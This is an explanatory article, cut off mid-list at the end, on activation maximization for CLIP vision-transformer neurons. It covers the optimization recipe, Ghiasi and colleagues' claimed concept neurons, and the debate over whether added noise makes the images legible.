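# Activation maximization on CLIP vision transformers: which parts yield legible images

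## CLIP image encoders and how an image is optimized for one of their parts

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from an image of random noise, and gradually adjusts the pixels to make the part respond more strongly. The resulting image is also called a feature visualization. Some of these images show fur, wheels or faces, and some show only coloured noise. Researchers developed the technique on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence, came later and have been harder to visualize. They include the image encoders of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to connect images with text.

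### CLIP and OpenCLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image network and a text network, which output vectors with the same number of dimensions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N with every caption in the batch by cosine similarity, which gives N² scores. The loss falls when the N true pairings score high and the N² − N false ones score low. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes about a billion false pairings.

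CLIP's image encoder outputs a vector whose individual coordinates have no assigned meaning, so a researcher must first choose what to optimize the image for. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, has an output unit for each object class, such as "ladybug", that a researcher can target directly.

OpenAI published weights for convolutional encoders and vision transformers but kept the training data private. OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used it to train the same transformer architectures and some larger ones on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Their largest training set held about two billion image-caption pairs. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, also reports OpenCLIP models in three of OpenAI's sizes, trained on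 400 million pairs with the original hyperparameters.

The two sets of weights are similar in overall quality but have different strengths. Cherti and colleagues tested the large model ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without training it on the labels. It reached 75.5% accuracy with OpenAI's weights and 75.2% with theirs. At finding the right image for a caption, their model scored 71.1% and OpenAI's 61.1%. They suspect that the training data caused the difference, since the architectures match and changing the batch size in control runs had little effect. OpenAI collected its image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 text queries, while LAION's makers kept pairs whose image and text were scored as similar by one of OpenAI's CLIP models.

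An OpenAI encoder and the OpenCLIP encoder with the same architecture have the same number of neurons in the same places, but there is no reason to expect neuron 500 of block 9 to respond to the same features in both. A result on OpenAI's weights should therefore be checked separately on OpenCLIP's. That check is not fully independent, because LAION used an OpenAI model to help choose its data.

### One image through ViT-B/16

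The encoders follow the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), with small changes. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the base size and 16 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

The encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, in 14 rows of 14. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The encoder puts a learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a vector encoding position to each of the resulting 197 vectors. After a normalization step, the sequence enters the first of 12 blocks.

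Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither replaces a token's vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. The residual stream is the running vector z, to which every part adds its output.

Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each attention layer in ViT-B/16 has 12 heads working in parallel. For every token, each head computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first.

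The feed-forward part treats each token separately. A first linear layer widens the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinearity acts on each of them, and a second linear layer brings them back to 768. A feed-forward expansion neuron is one of the 3,072 values, read after the nonlinearity. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) took most of their targets from these neurons in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*. The original design uses GELU as the nonlinearity, but OpenAI's models use a variant, QuickGELU, according to the documentation of *open clip*, the OpenCLIP code repository. Loading the weights with the wrong function therefore gives slightly wrong neuron values.

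ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks with 3,072 expansion neurons each, or 36,864 in total. ViT-B/32 has the same number, since its larger patches change only the number of tokens. ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks with 4,096 each, or 98,304 in total. After the last block, the encoder takes only the class token, normalizes it and maps it to the image embedding.

A researcher can choose a target at any of these points:

| Place | Numbers per token, ViT-B/16 | Numbers per token, ViT-L/14 |
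|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys or values (each, per block) | 768, in 12 heads of 64 | 1,024, in 16 heads of 64 |
| Output of the attention part (per block) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward expansion (per block) | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Output of the feed-forward part (per block) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Residual stream (after either addition) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Final image embedding (class token only) | 512 | 768 |

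The target can be a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the layer's output, or a direction, which is a vector v in the same space. A direction's activation is the dot product of v with the layer's output. A neuron is the special case where v is 1 at that neuron's coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

Every coordinate before the final embedding has a separate value for each token, 197 in ViT-B/16, so one must also choose which tokens to optimize. Maximizing the sum over all patches favors an image full of whatever the neuron detects. Maximizing the value at one patch leaves the rest of the image almost unconstrained. CLIP reads only the class token after the last block, so the feed-forward activations of the patch tokens in that block never reach the output, and an image optimized for them shows something the model does not use.

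### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Write f(x) for the activation of the target when the network receives image x. Activation maximization looks for

x* = arg max [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where R is a penalty on images that look unnatural and λ sets its weight. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the same problem without the penalty. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, but the whole chain from pixels to activation is differentiable, so the gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should move. The program repeats the update

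x ← x + η ∇ [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

for some hundreds or thousands of steps, with a small step size η. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. It finds a local maximum, and which one depends on the starting noise and on any randomness along the way. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, made use of this and treated the variation between runs as a way to see different facets of a unit.

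*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that, with no penalty or other constraint, the method produces an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns (fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next) to which the network responds strongly. Carefully tuning the step size did not help. In long runs, some of what the neuron really detects did appear under the noise.

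A rough calculation shows why. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 adjustable numbers. If each changes by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises f, then f rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Over 150,528 terms, that sum can be large even when no single change is visible. It doesn't depend on whether neighbouring pixels change together, as they must to form an edge or an eye. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so the network had little opportunity during training to learn to ignore high-frequency patterns. Adversarial examples, images with invisible changes that make a network misclassify them, exploit the same sensitivity.

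According to Olah and colleagues, the architecture is also a cause, because convolutions and pooling layers that skip pixels create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. This explanation applies only loosely to a vision transformer, which has no pooling layers and only one such step, dividing the image into patches.

The objective contains nothing that favours natural-looking images, so each remedy supplies such a bias (an image prior). One remedy is the penalty R, often total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is small for smooth images and large for noise, but it also penalizes real edges.

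A second remedy is to transform the image at random before every step, so the program in effect maximizes the average of f over many slightly different versions. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect on f after a small shift, while a dog's face still has its effect. In a vision transformer, a shift also moves the image relative to the patch grid, so a pattern tuned to one patch then spans two.

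The third option is to change what the program adjusts. Instead of pixels, it can adjust the coefficients of the image's Fourier transform. These are the strengths and offsets of the waves that add up to the image, scaled so that fine waves have no advantage. The maxima of f stay where they were, but the optimization takes a different path and ends at a different maximum. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) also fixes the strength of each wave at its usual value in natural images and optimizes only the offsets. Other researchers adjust the input to an image generator, which then produces the pixels. For example, *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt for a diffusion model so that the generated picture excites chosen neurons.

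A stronger prior makes the picture look more like a photograph, but it also makes it harder to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. Remedies also don't work equally well on every architecture. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the same Fourier recipe with random transformations to three convolutional classifiers and a ViT-B/16 classifier (not CLIP). Judging by eye, they found the transformer's pictures more abstract and diffuse.

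### When an optimized image counts as legible

An optimized image is legible if a person can name what it shows and that content matches the natural images that most activate the same target. The second condition is needed because an image can be easy to name and still mislead about what activates the target.

One unit that Olah and colleagues examined responded to fur texture, but its first optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Someone who saw only that image would have called the unit a dog detector with some confidence. Further images, optimized to differ from one another, mostly kept the fur and sometimes lost the eyes, and the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. A reader's interpretation also depends on which images the authors chose to print.

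Comparison with top-activating dataset images guards against part of this. The researcher runs a large set of images through the network and keeps those with the highest activation. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) does this for every feed-forward neuron of a CLIP image encoder, using simple drawn shapes, and OpenAI combined top-activating images with optimized ones in its first work on convolutional CLIP. The method can find only what the dataset contains, so a neuron for something rare in ImageNet may look meaningless on ImageNet. For OpenAI's weights, researchers have to use a dataset other than the training set, which is private. It can also be hard to tell which part of a photograph causes the activation, since dog eyes, for example, usually appear with dog faces.

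Disagreement between an optimized image and the top photographs is also hard to interpret. Another unit in the same study responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single optimized image of such a polysemantic neuron may show one of its subjects while the top photographs show another, even when the optimization worked properly.

Tests with people can score how well images explain a unit, so the assessment doesn't rest on the author's judgment. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with top-activating photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units picked for their clarity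 than for random ones, and the difference was not significant.

The same group set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They covered a different spot in each of two copies of a photograph and asked participants which copy would activate the unit more. Participants were right 67% of the time with optimized images for reference, about as often with photographs, and 60% of the time with no reference. The optimized images were therefore informative, but they were no more informative than a handful of well-chosen photographs in either experiment. Both experiments used Inception V1, a convolutional classifier from 2015, and the scores may not transfer to CLIP.

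An optimized image can score well even if the network processes it differently from a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared the activations that optimized images and photographs produce in Inception V1, using units that each stand for one class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from cat photographs were about as different from those of an optimized cat image as from those of photographs of other classes, such as flowers or airplanes. The activations from the cat photographs and the optimized image became more similar only in the last third.

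Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activation, even with their activation values, do not determine how a unit behaves in between. For any unit, another could have the same extremes but differ so much elsewhere that no prediction method is guaranteed to beat always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and the 82% in the first experiment shows that people can often do much better on the units in a trained network. But that experiment drew its test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, so it gives no evidence about the middle, where most photographs fall.

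## Feed-forward neurons in base-size CLIP transformers

The earliest recorded results for CLIP's transformers come from a December 2022 study by Ghiasi and colleagues. They argued that success on a vision transformer depends on choosing the right part to target. Targeting queries, keys and values produced high-frequency noise, while targeting feed-forward expansion neurons produced images with recognisable content. Their tables list 38 vision transformers, none of them CLIP, but an appendix has galleries for two CLIP encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. Based on the CLIP images, they also claimed that training on captions gives a transformer neurons for abstract concepts such as death and music.

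### The recipe

Each target is one coordinate i of the expansion layer in block l, read after the GELU. Write A(l, p, i) for its value at patch p. The objective adds up that value over all patches:

L(x, l, i) = Σₚ A(l, p, i)

The sum has 196 terms in ViT-B/16 and 49 in ViT-B/32. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a patch where the neuron is inactive takes almost nothing away from the sum. The full problem adds a penalty on total variation, TV, and runs over several randomly altered copies aₖ(x) of the image:

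x* = arg max Σₖ [ L(aₖ(x), l, i) − λ TV(aₖ(x)) ]

For example, ViT-B/16 would cut an image of 32 by 32 pixels into four patches. Suppose the neuron's values there are 0.1, 2.0, 1.5 and −0.1, which sum to 3.5. The image has 5,952 pairs of neighbouring colour values. If neighbours differ by 0.2 on average, the total variation (taken as the sum of absolute differences) is about 1,190, and at the study's weight of 0.00005 the penalty is 0.06. In a noisy image where neighbours differ by 1.0 on average, the penalty is 0.30. If both images excite the neuron equally, the smooth one scores 3.44 after subtracting the penalty and the noisy one scores 3.20.

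The paper's formula has a plus sign before the total-variation term, where the formula here has a minus. Since the program maximizes the expression, a plus would reward noise, and the noisy image in the example would score higher, 3.80 to 3.56. The plus is almost certainly a slip in the notation, because the paper's text calls the term a penalty. The same group had earlier developed *Plug-In Inversion*, a method for visualizing whole classes. Its slides also show total variation with a plus sign, but inside a loss that the program minimizes, where a plus is correct. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with two of the same authors, repeats the slip by maximizing an expression with a plus before the penalty. It also prints a formula for classifiers that, read literally, would maximize the classification error on the class it is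 meant to show. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should subtract the term.

The appendix gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Total-variation weight λ | 0.00005 |
| Jitter | random shift of up to 32 pixels, horizontally and vertically |
| Colour shift | random contrast and random offset |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation falling linearly from 0.5 to 0 |
| Altered copies per step | 8 |
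| Optimizer | Adam, β = (0.5, 0.99), 400 steps |
| Learning rate | from 0.1 down to 0 on a cosine curve |

Adam is a standard optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each pixel value. The colour shift and the noise have simple formulas:

CS(x) = σx + μ

GS(x) = x + ε

The factor σ lies between 1/e and e (0.37 to 2.72) and changes the contrast. The offset μ has one value between −1 and 1 for each colour channel and changes brightness and tint. The noise ε has a separate random value at every pixel. The program samples new values of all three at every step.

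The colour shift and the use of several copies at once come from *Plug-In Inversion*, by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues. They objected that penalties such as total variation need separate tuning for each network, whereas one set of random alterations works for many. The neuron study brings total variation back with the same weight for every model, but the effect of that weight varies. Both CLIP encoders take images of the same size, but the activation sum for ViT-B/32 covers a quarter as many patches as the sum for ViT-B/16. At equal activation per patch, the penalty is therefore four times as large relative to the activation sum in ViT-B/32.

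A jitter of 32 pixels can move the image by two patches in ViT-B/16 and by one in ViT-B/32. The colour shift keeps the image from depending on exact colour values. Noise is added after the contrast change, so lowering the contrast weakens the pattern but not the noise. At the lowest contrast, a pattern of strength 1 shrinks to 0.37, while the noise keeps its full strength, initially 0.5. To remain visible, a pattern has to extend over many pixels. As the noise decreases, finer detail can appear.

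The paper calls the noise step Gaussian smoothing because it smooths the objective, by averaging it over noisy copies of the image, rather than blurring the image itself. The main text gives the noise a constant standard deviation of 1, but in the appendix the standard deviation falls over the run. The appendix probably reflects what was actually run, since it describes the schedule in detail. It is disputed whether the noise is what makes the images legible.

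### Five neurons from CLIP

The paper discusses five CLIP neurons individually. It doesn't specify which of the two encoders they belong to, though it uses ViT-B/16 for most of its demonstrations. It shows each optimized image beside ImageNet photographs that strongly activate the same neuron.

Activation maximization on a neuron in layer 5 produced an image with sharp boundaries, like several pictures placed side by side. The two ImageNet images that activate the neuron most strongly are also composites. One contains more than one picture of an airport, and the other shows an iPod being taken apart in stages. Ghiasi and colleagues suggested that the neuron may detect what captions call "before and after" or "step-by-step".

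For a second neuron, the optimized image and the photographs all show scenes from a raised viewpoint. This neuron was connected with the phrase "from above".

The optimized image for a third neuron shows a crowd of people. The photographs for the same neuron show many copies of other things, so the authors concluded that it responds more to repetition than to the kind of object.

The remaining two neurons, both in layer 10, are the evidence for the claim about concepts. One produced skull-like shapes alongside tombstones. The photographs next to it include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The authors named its subject morbidity and called it a "death neuron". The other produced a disco ball, and its photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player, recording equipment and a performer. The authors named its subject music.

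A person can name the content of all five optimized images. Legibility also requires that an image match the top photographs, and the five vary in how well they do. The raised-viewpoint and composite images match well. The morbidity image shows bones, as do some of its photographs, but has nothing obvious in common with the photographs of weapons. The crowd image resembles its photographs only in containing many similar things. The music image shows a disco ball, which the paper does not mention among the music photographs.

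In the last two cases, the label came mostly from the photographs. Someone who saw only the optimized images would probably have labeled them "crowd" and "disco ball". The evidence for a music neuron is therefore mainly a set of photographs that anyone could have found without optimizing an image, though this is not a failure of the method.

For each of the two layer-10 neurons, the paper prints seven of the ten photographs with the highest activation and doesn't explain why it left out the other three. If the missing photographs showed something other than zombies or loudspeakers, such as wristwatches, the neuron would look polysemantic.

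### The same recipe on classifiers

The same method produced images of more ordinary things when applied to transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B/16 produced something like gravel. The photograph that activated it most shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and a patch-by-patch activation map shows that the neuron responded to the pebbles but not the lizard. A layer-6 neuron responded to grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, it responded only to the background. A neuron in the last layer responded to shopping carts.

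Ghiasi and colleagues saw the images from a ViT-B/32 classifier progress from edges and textures in early layers to parts of objects in middle layers and whole objects in late layers. Researchers had described the same order in convolutional networks years before. The CLIP examples fit this order loosely. The neuron for picture boundaries is in layer 5, where a response to long straight edges would be unsurprising, and the two supposed concept neurons are in layer 10 of 12.

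*From Colors to Classes* (2025) later supported this progression with a different method. It labelled neurons in several vision transformers automatically, without optimizing any images. For each neuron, it used CLIP's image and text embeddings to find the word in a list that best matched the neuron's most activating images. It kept the word only if the match exceeded a threshold, because some neurons may not have a clear label. The labels run from colours to object classes.

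The maps of activation by patch also help explain why summing over patches works. A neuron's response mostly stays near the object that causes it, even though every patch in a transformer can use information from every other patch from the first layer. Blacking out a growing share of the patches on which a neuron was active reduced its activation roughly in proportion. An image can therefore raise the sum by repeating the content that activates the neuron across patches.

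The last layer was the exception, with the shopping-cart neuron active fairly evenly over the whole picture. When the classifier's final layer, which had learned to read the class token, was applied to single patch tokens instead, accuracy still averaged 75.75%, against 84.20% in normal use. After the last block, then, nearly every token holds the information needed to name the object. This test used the ViT-B/16 classifier. The paper gives no corresponding figure for CLIP, where the result may differ because the training objective is different.

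Transformers gave better backgrounds than convolutional networks in the optimized images, which raised the question of whether they also use backgrounds more. The paper tested this by masking the main object in ImageNet photographs. With only the background visible, ViT-B/16 kept 31.6% of its top-five accuracy, and the convolutional ResNet-50 kept 18.7%. The masks were imperfect because they were rectangular, but the result could have contradicted the impression from the images. The claim about CLIP's concept neurons also began as an impression from pictures, but the paper contains no comparable test of it.

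### Whether captions produce concept neurons

There is a plausible argument that CLIP should have neurons for broad concepts that ImageNet classifiers lack. A classifier has to separate a thousand classes and gains nothing from grouping a speaker with a record player. CLIP has to match images with captions, which contain prepositions, adjectives and general themes as well as nouns. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore expected CLIP to have neurons for these, found several, and wrote that they are absent from transformers trained only as classifiers. Kazemi and colleagues later summarized the result as showing that CLIP's features respond to meaning rather than to visual characteristics. *How Vision Transformers See*, a summary for general readers, also reported that a CLIP neuron responded to music and that ViT-B/16 showed no such behaviour.

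This is right only if the neurons respond to concepts rather than to a visual feature the images share, such neurons are more common in CLIP than in classifiers, and the captions are the reason they are more common.

A simpler visual explanation is possible for some of the examples. Composite pictures have long straight borders with unrelated content on either side, and a neuron that detects such borders would respond to the airport and the iPod without any connection to the words "before and after". For the music neuron, the disco ball, the loudspeaker cones and the record on a turntable are all round, but roundness doesn't account for the performer, so it may not be the full explanation. The paper's claim that the photographs have nothing visual in common is based on looking at them.

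A better test of whether the neuron responds to music would be to check that it responds to violins and sheet music, and much less to wheels, plates and clocks. Drawings and written words would be a harder test. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which studied convolutional CLIP, reported neurons that respond to one concept in photographs, in drawings and in images of its name, which suggests that CLIP training can produce such neurons. The transformer study used only ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects.

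The suggested links to caption phrases could be tested with CLIP's text encoder, for example by setting the layer-5 neuron to zero and checking whether composite pictures then match the caption "before and after" less well, compared with other captions. High activation alone doesn't show that the model uses a neuron for anything. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies neurons through their effect on the model's output.

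Judging the second point, frequency, requires a count of such neurons. The five in the main text would be about 0.014% of the 36,864 in ViT-B/16. The appendix galleries show more, but the paper doesn't say how the authors chose those neurons or how many images they rejected. Suppose that one neuron in 5,000 has top photographs that suggest an abstract theme by chance. An encoder of this size would then contain about seven such neurons, and a thorough search would find them even if the model had learned no concepts. Showing that the classifiers lack concept neurons would likewise require searching them as thoroughly as CLIP, and the paper describes no such search.

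Counting the neurons that yield legible images would have been practical, at least for a sample. According to the paper, optimizing an image took at most 90 seconds on one consumer graphics card. A random sample of 100 neurons would therefore have taken at most two and a half hours per model, while covering every neuron in ViT-B/16 would have taken up to about 38 days. People could then have judged the sample's images without knowing which model each came from.

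Automatic scoring would avoid some of the human work. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* counts which features occur in each neuron's top images from a set of 500 drawings, and calls a neuron selective if the counts have low entropy, meaning that a few features account for most of them. Drawings of simple shapes can't reveal a music neuron, but the same score would work on photographs with theme labels. The automatic labels in *From Colors to Classes* are less suitable because they come from CLIP's embeddings. If CLIP places speakers and turntables near the word "music", the method will tend to find music neurons in any network whose top images contain both.

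Even a clear difference in frequency would not settle the third point, because CLIP and the classifiers differ in their training images and objectives as well as in captions. CLIP learned from web images, where composites, posters and album covers are common, while the classifiers learned from photographs with one label each. A neuron for composites could arise from training on many composites, without any influence from language.

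To isolate the effect of language, a researcher could train one architecture twice on the same images, once with captions and once without, and count the concept neurons in both. Without captions, the model could learn to match two altered copies of the same image, which removes the text but keeps CLIP's comparison between the examples in a batch. If the neurons for death and music appeared only with captions, that would be strong evidence for the claim. The five examples show that a CLIP transformer contains some neurons whose top images share a theme, but they give little indication of how many there are and no evidence about whether language is responsible.

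### Which weights, and later reruns

The only source the paper gives for its CLIP weights is timm, a library of pretrained image models, and the paper's table of timm models doesn't list CLIP. The images could therefore come from either OpenAI's weights or OpenCLIP's, and the neurons in one model may not correspond to those in the other.

Hugging Face's *pytorch-image-models v0.6.11* (2022), a set of release notes, lists new CLIP image encoders in sizes B/32, L/14, H/14 and g/14 on 23 September 2022, less than three months before the study appeared. Their weights were trained on LAION-2B, which makes them OpenCLIP weights, so the study's ViT-B/32 images may well show an OpenCLIP model. ViT-B/16 isn't on the list. Its weights could have come from OpenAI directly or from the library's development version, since *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models* (2023) notes that updates after 10 October 2022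 were available only there or in pre-releases.

The paper mentions GELU and not OpenAI's QuickGELU, but it is describing vision transformers in general, so this doesn't show which weights it used. Until someone matches the printed neurons against both sets of weights, the safest label for these results is "CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, weights unspecified". A match would be simple to check for any neuron whose layer and number are known, by running ImageNet through both candidates and comparing the photographs that activate it most.

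In *CLIP-ViT-Visualization*, zer0int (2024) rewrote the original released code for CLIP alone, with support for all of OpenAI's CLIP models, and later added a script that gives the same result on every run. The accompanying description mentions neurons that yield a cat or a rose and warns that others yield violent or explicit content. This is independent evidence that the method produces recognizable images on OpenAI's weights, but it is anecdotal and includes no count of how many neurons gave a clear result.

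A second release, zer0int's *CLIP-ViT-L-14-336-L20-features*, uses a larger model and comes closer to an unselected sample. It contains 8,192 files for layer 20 of a ViT-L/14 encoder, which is consistent with one image and one caption for each of the layer's 4,096 expansion neurons. One caption reads "a close up of a spider on a colorful background". People could produce the count that the original study lacks by comparing each image in a collection like this with the neuron's top photographs. The captions alone aren't enough, because a caption can describe what an image looks like without showing that the neuron responds to the same thing in other images.

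The original group's later work went in other directions. Ghiasi's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models* (2022), includes the comparison between training on labels and training with language, so it adds no independent test. Kazemi and colleagues used both OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's versions of ViT-B/16, but they optimized images to match captions, not to activate individual neurons. Their images give evidence about what the final embedding contains, but can't show whether layer 10 of either model has a neuron for music.

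## Whether added noise makes the images legible, and what people can do with them

The recipe Ghiasi and colleagues used on CLIP adds random noise to the image at every step, and a published objection to their images concerns this noise. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) set out to compare how well people can understand individual units (neurons or whole channels of a convolutional layer) in nine networks, two of them vision transformers. Their own method for optimizing images, built for convolutional networks, gave incoherent pictures on a transformer's feed-forward layers. Ghiasi and colleagues' recipe seemed to give intelligible ones, but the images became unintelligible when Zimmermann and colleagues removed or reduced the noise.

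They described the noise step as "effectively performing a random search in image space". They left both transformers out of the part of their experiment that used optimized images, so they did not measure how useful a CLIP transformer's optimized images are to people.

The objection is three sentences in an appendix, with no pictures or measurements. The group that raised it doesn't say whether they tried the recipe on the CLIP transformer, the ImageNet one or both. Ghiasi and colleagues wrote only that the noise improved their images. They cited two earlier uses of noise: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples. Both groups therefore agree that the noise helps, but they disagree about whether that makes the images untrustworthy, which depends partly on what the noise does.

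### Gradient ascent or random search

The recipe combines the gradients from its eight noisy copies and updates the original image with the result, so the noise never becomes part of the image. By contrast, a random search, which needs no gradient, changes the image at random, measures the activation, and favours the changes that raised it.

The two procedures are nevertheless closely related. Write f(x) for the activation, s for the size of the noise, and e for a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one for each colour value in the image. With noise, the program in effect maximizes the average

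F(x) = E[ f(x + s·e) ]

where E means the average over all possible noise. The gradient of F has two equivalent forms:

∇F(x) = E[ ∇f(x + s·e) ]

∇F(x) = E[ f(x + s·e) · e ] / s

The first is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, which the recipe estimates from its eight samples. The second is a random-search estimate that uses no gradients of f. It multiplies each noise pattern by the activation that the pattern produced, so patterns that raised the activation count for more.

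The two forms agree because they compute the same change in F. F(x) is a weighted average of f over all images, with the largest weights on images close to x. When x moves slightly, one way to compute the change in F is to move every noisy copy along with x and record how f changes at each copy, which gives the first form. The other is to leave the copies in place and change their weights. Copies ahead of the movement gain weight and those behind it lose weight. For normally distributed noise, the weight of the copy at x + s·e changes at a relative rate of e/s, which gives the second form.

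Both forms give 6 for a one-pixel image with f(x) = x², x = 3 and s = 0.5. The first form is the average of 2(3 + 0.5e), which is 6 because e averages zero. The second is the average of (9 + 3e + 0.25e²)·e / 0.5. After multiplying out, the terms with e and e³ average zero and e² averages 1, which leaves 3 / 0.5 = 6.

The two forms agree only on average over all possible noise, and with eight samples they are very different. If f is linear, a single noisy gradient is exact, but a single noisy activation gives information about the slope in only one random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A random-search estimate from eight samples would have a correlation of about √(8/150,528), or 0.007, with the true gradient. A run of 400 steps uses 3,200 noisy copies, far fewer than the 150,528 values to be set.

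The recognisable content must come from the network's gradients, since the noise is equally strong everywhere in the image and at every level of detail. A literal random search with this budget would almost certainly fail to draw a skull or a disco ball. "Random search" is therefore the wrong description of how the program finds its direction, though it is right in a looser sense. A gradient averaged over eight copies still varies from step to step, so the image wanders a little and can escape a poor local maximum. Ordinary network training has the same property, since each step uses a random batch of examples.

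### What the noise changes

The calculation shows that the recipe is a valid way to maximize F, which is different from maximizing f. An image that maximizes F excites the neuron strongly when noise is added to the image, but another image may excite the neuron more when neither has noise.

The difference is mostly in the fine structure of f. Suppose f includes a ripple, sin(kx), along some direction. Averaging over noise of size s multiplies the ripple's height by exp(−k²s²/2). When k = 10, the ripple repeats every 0.63 units. Noise of size 0.1 then leaves 61% of its height, and noise of size 0.5 leaves less than 0.001%. Averaging changes broad slopes little and leaves a perfectly straight slope unchanged.

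This may explain what Zimmermann and colleagues saw. If narrow ripples dominate a transformer's gradient, following it leads to meaningless fine patterns. Enough noise averages the ripples away and leaves the broader trend, which may correspond to something a person can recognise. However, the mathematics does not guarantee a legible result, because whether the broader trend looks like a skull, for example, depends on the network. If a neuron's activation rose linearly with some invisible fine pattern, noise would not remove that response from the gradient.

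On this account, the noise is an image prior, like random shifts and rotations. The convolutional method the critics used also relies on random transformations, so an objection to random alterations in general would apply to their own images too.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is still a much more severe change than shifting a photograph by a few pixels. The shifted photograph is an ordinary photograph, and a network should respond to it in nearly the same way as to the original. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise pushes about a third of the values in a mid-grey area out of the possible range. The network may process such an input quite differently from a photograph, in which case the gradient describes how the neuron behaves on inputs that never occur in use.

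The recipe reduces this problem by lowering the noise to zero over the run, so the last steps follow the gradient of f on noise-free copies. But the step size also falls to zero. The optimizer, Adam, usually changes a pixel's colour value by no more than about the learning rate in one step. With the published settings, the noise is below 0.05 only in the last 40 of the 400 steps, and the learning rates of those steps add up to about 0.03, which roughly limits how much a colour value can change in this phase. The learning rates of the first 200 steps, when the noise is 0.25 or more, add up to about 16.

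The noisy phase therefore determines nearly everything visible in the final image. The noise-free phase is too short to show whether the image is stable without noise. If ordinary gradient ascent would turn the skull back into static, 40 tiny steps might not be enough to make the change visible.

### An ablation to settle the dispute

The dispute could be settled by changing one part of the recipe at a time, on the same randomly chosen neurons and from the same starting images:

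| Change to the recipe | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Leave out the noise and keep everything else | Do the images depend on the noise, and does it raise or lower the final activation? |
| Replace the noise with another image prior | Is noise needed, or is any sufficiently strong prior enough? |
| Keep the noise but use activations in place of gradients | Can a random search with the same budget produce the images? |
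| Continue from a finished image at full step size, without noise | Does the legible content survive? |
| Use a network with shuffled weights | Does the recipe create structure without a trained network? |

The first change matters most, provided the researcher measures the activation of each finished image without added noise. If the noise-free run ends with an illegible image and a higher activation than the noisy run, the noise is selecting a legible image from the many that excite the neuron. That image can still be informative, but it isn't what excites the neuron most. If the noise-free run ends with a lower activation, the noise is helping the optimizer find a higher maximum, and the objection is much weaker.

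For convolutional networks, the critics first recorded the highest activation that any ImageNet photograph produced in the unit, then kept only optimized images that at least matched it. The same check would help here, because a transformer image that fails it would be weak evidence about the neuron, even if the image is easy to recognise.

### Testing the images on people

The human experiment applied the task from the earlier work on Inception V1 to nine networks:

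- GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1), DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, all convolutional;
- ResNet-50 in three versions: one trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, one trained to resist adversarial examples, and one trained as a CLIP encoder;
- the transformer ViT-B in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one trained as a CLIP encoder.

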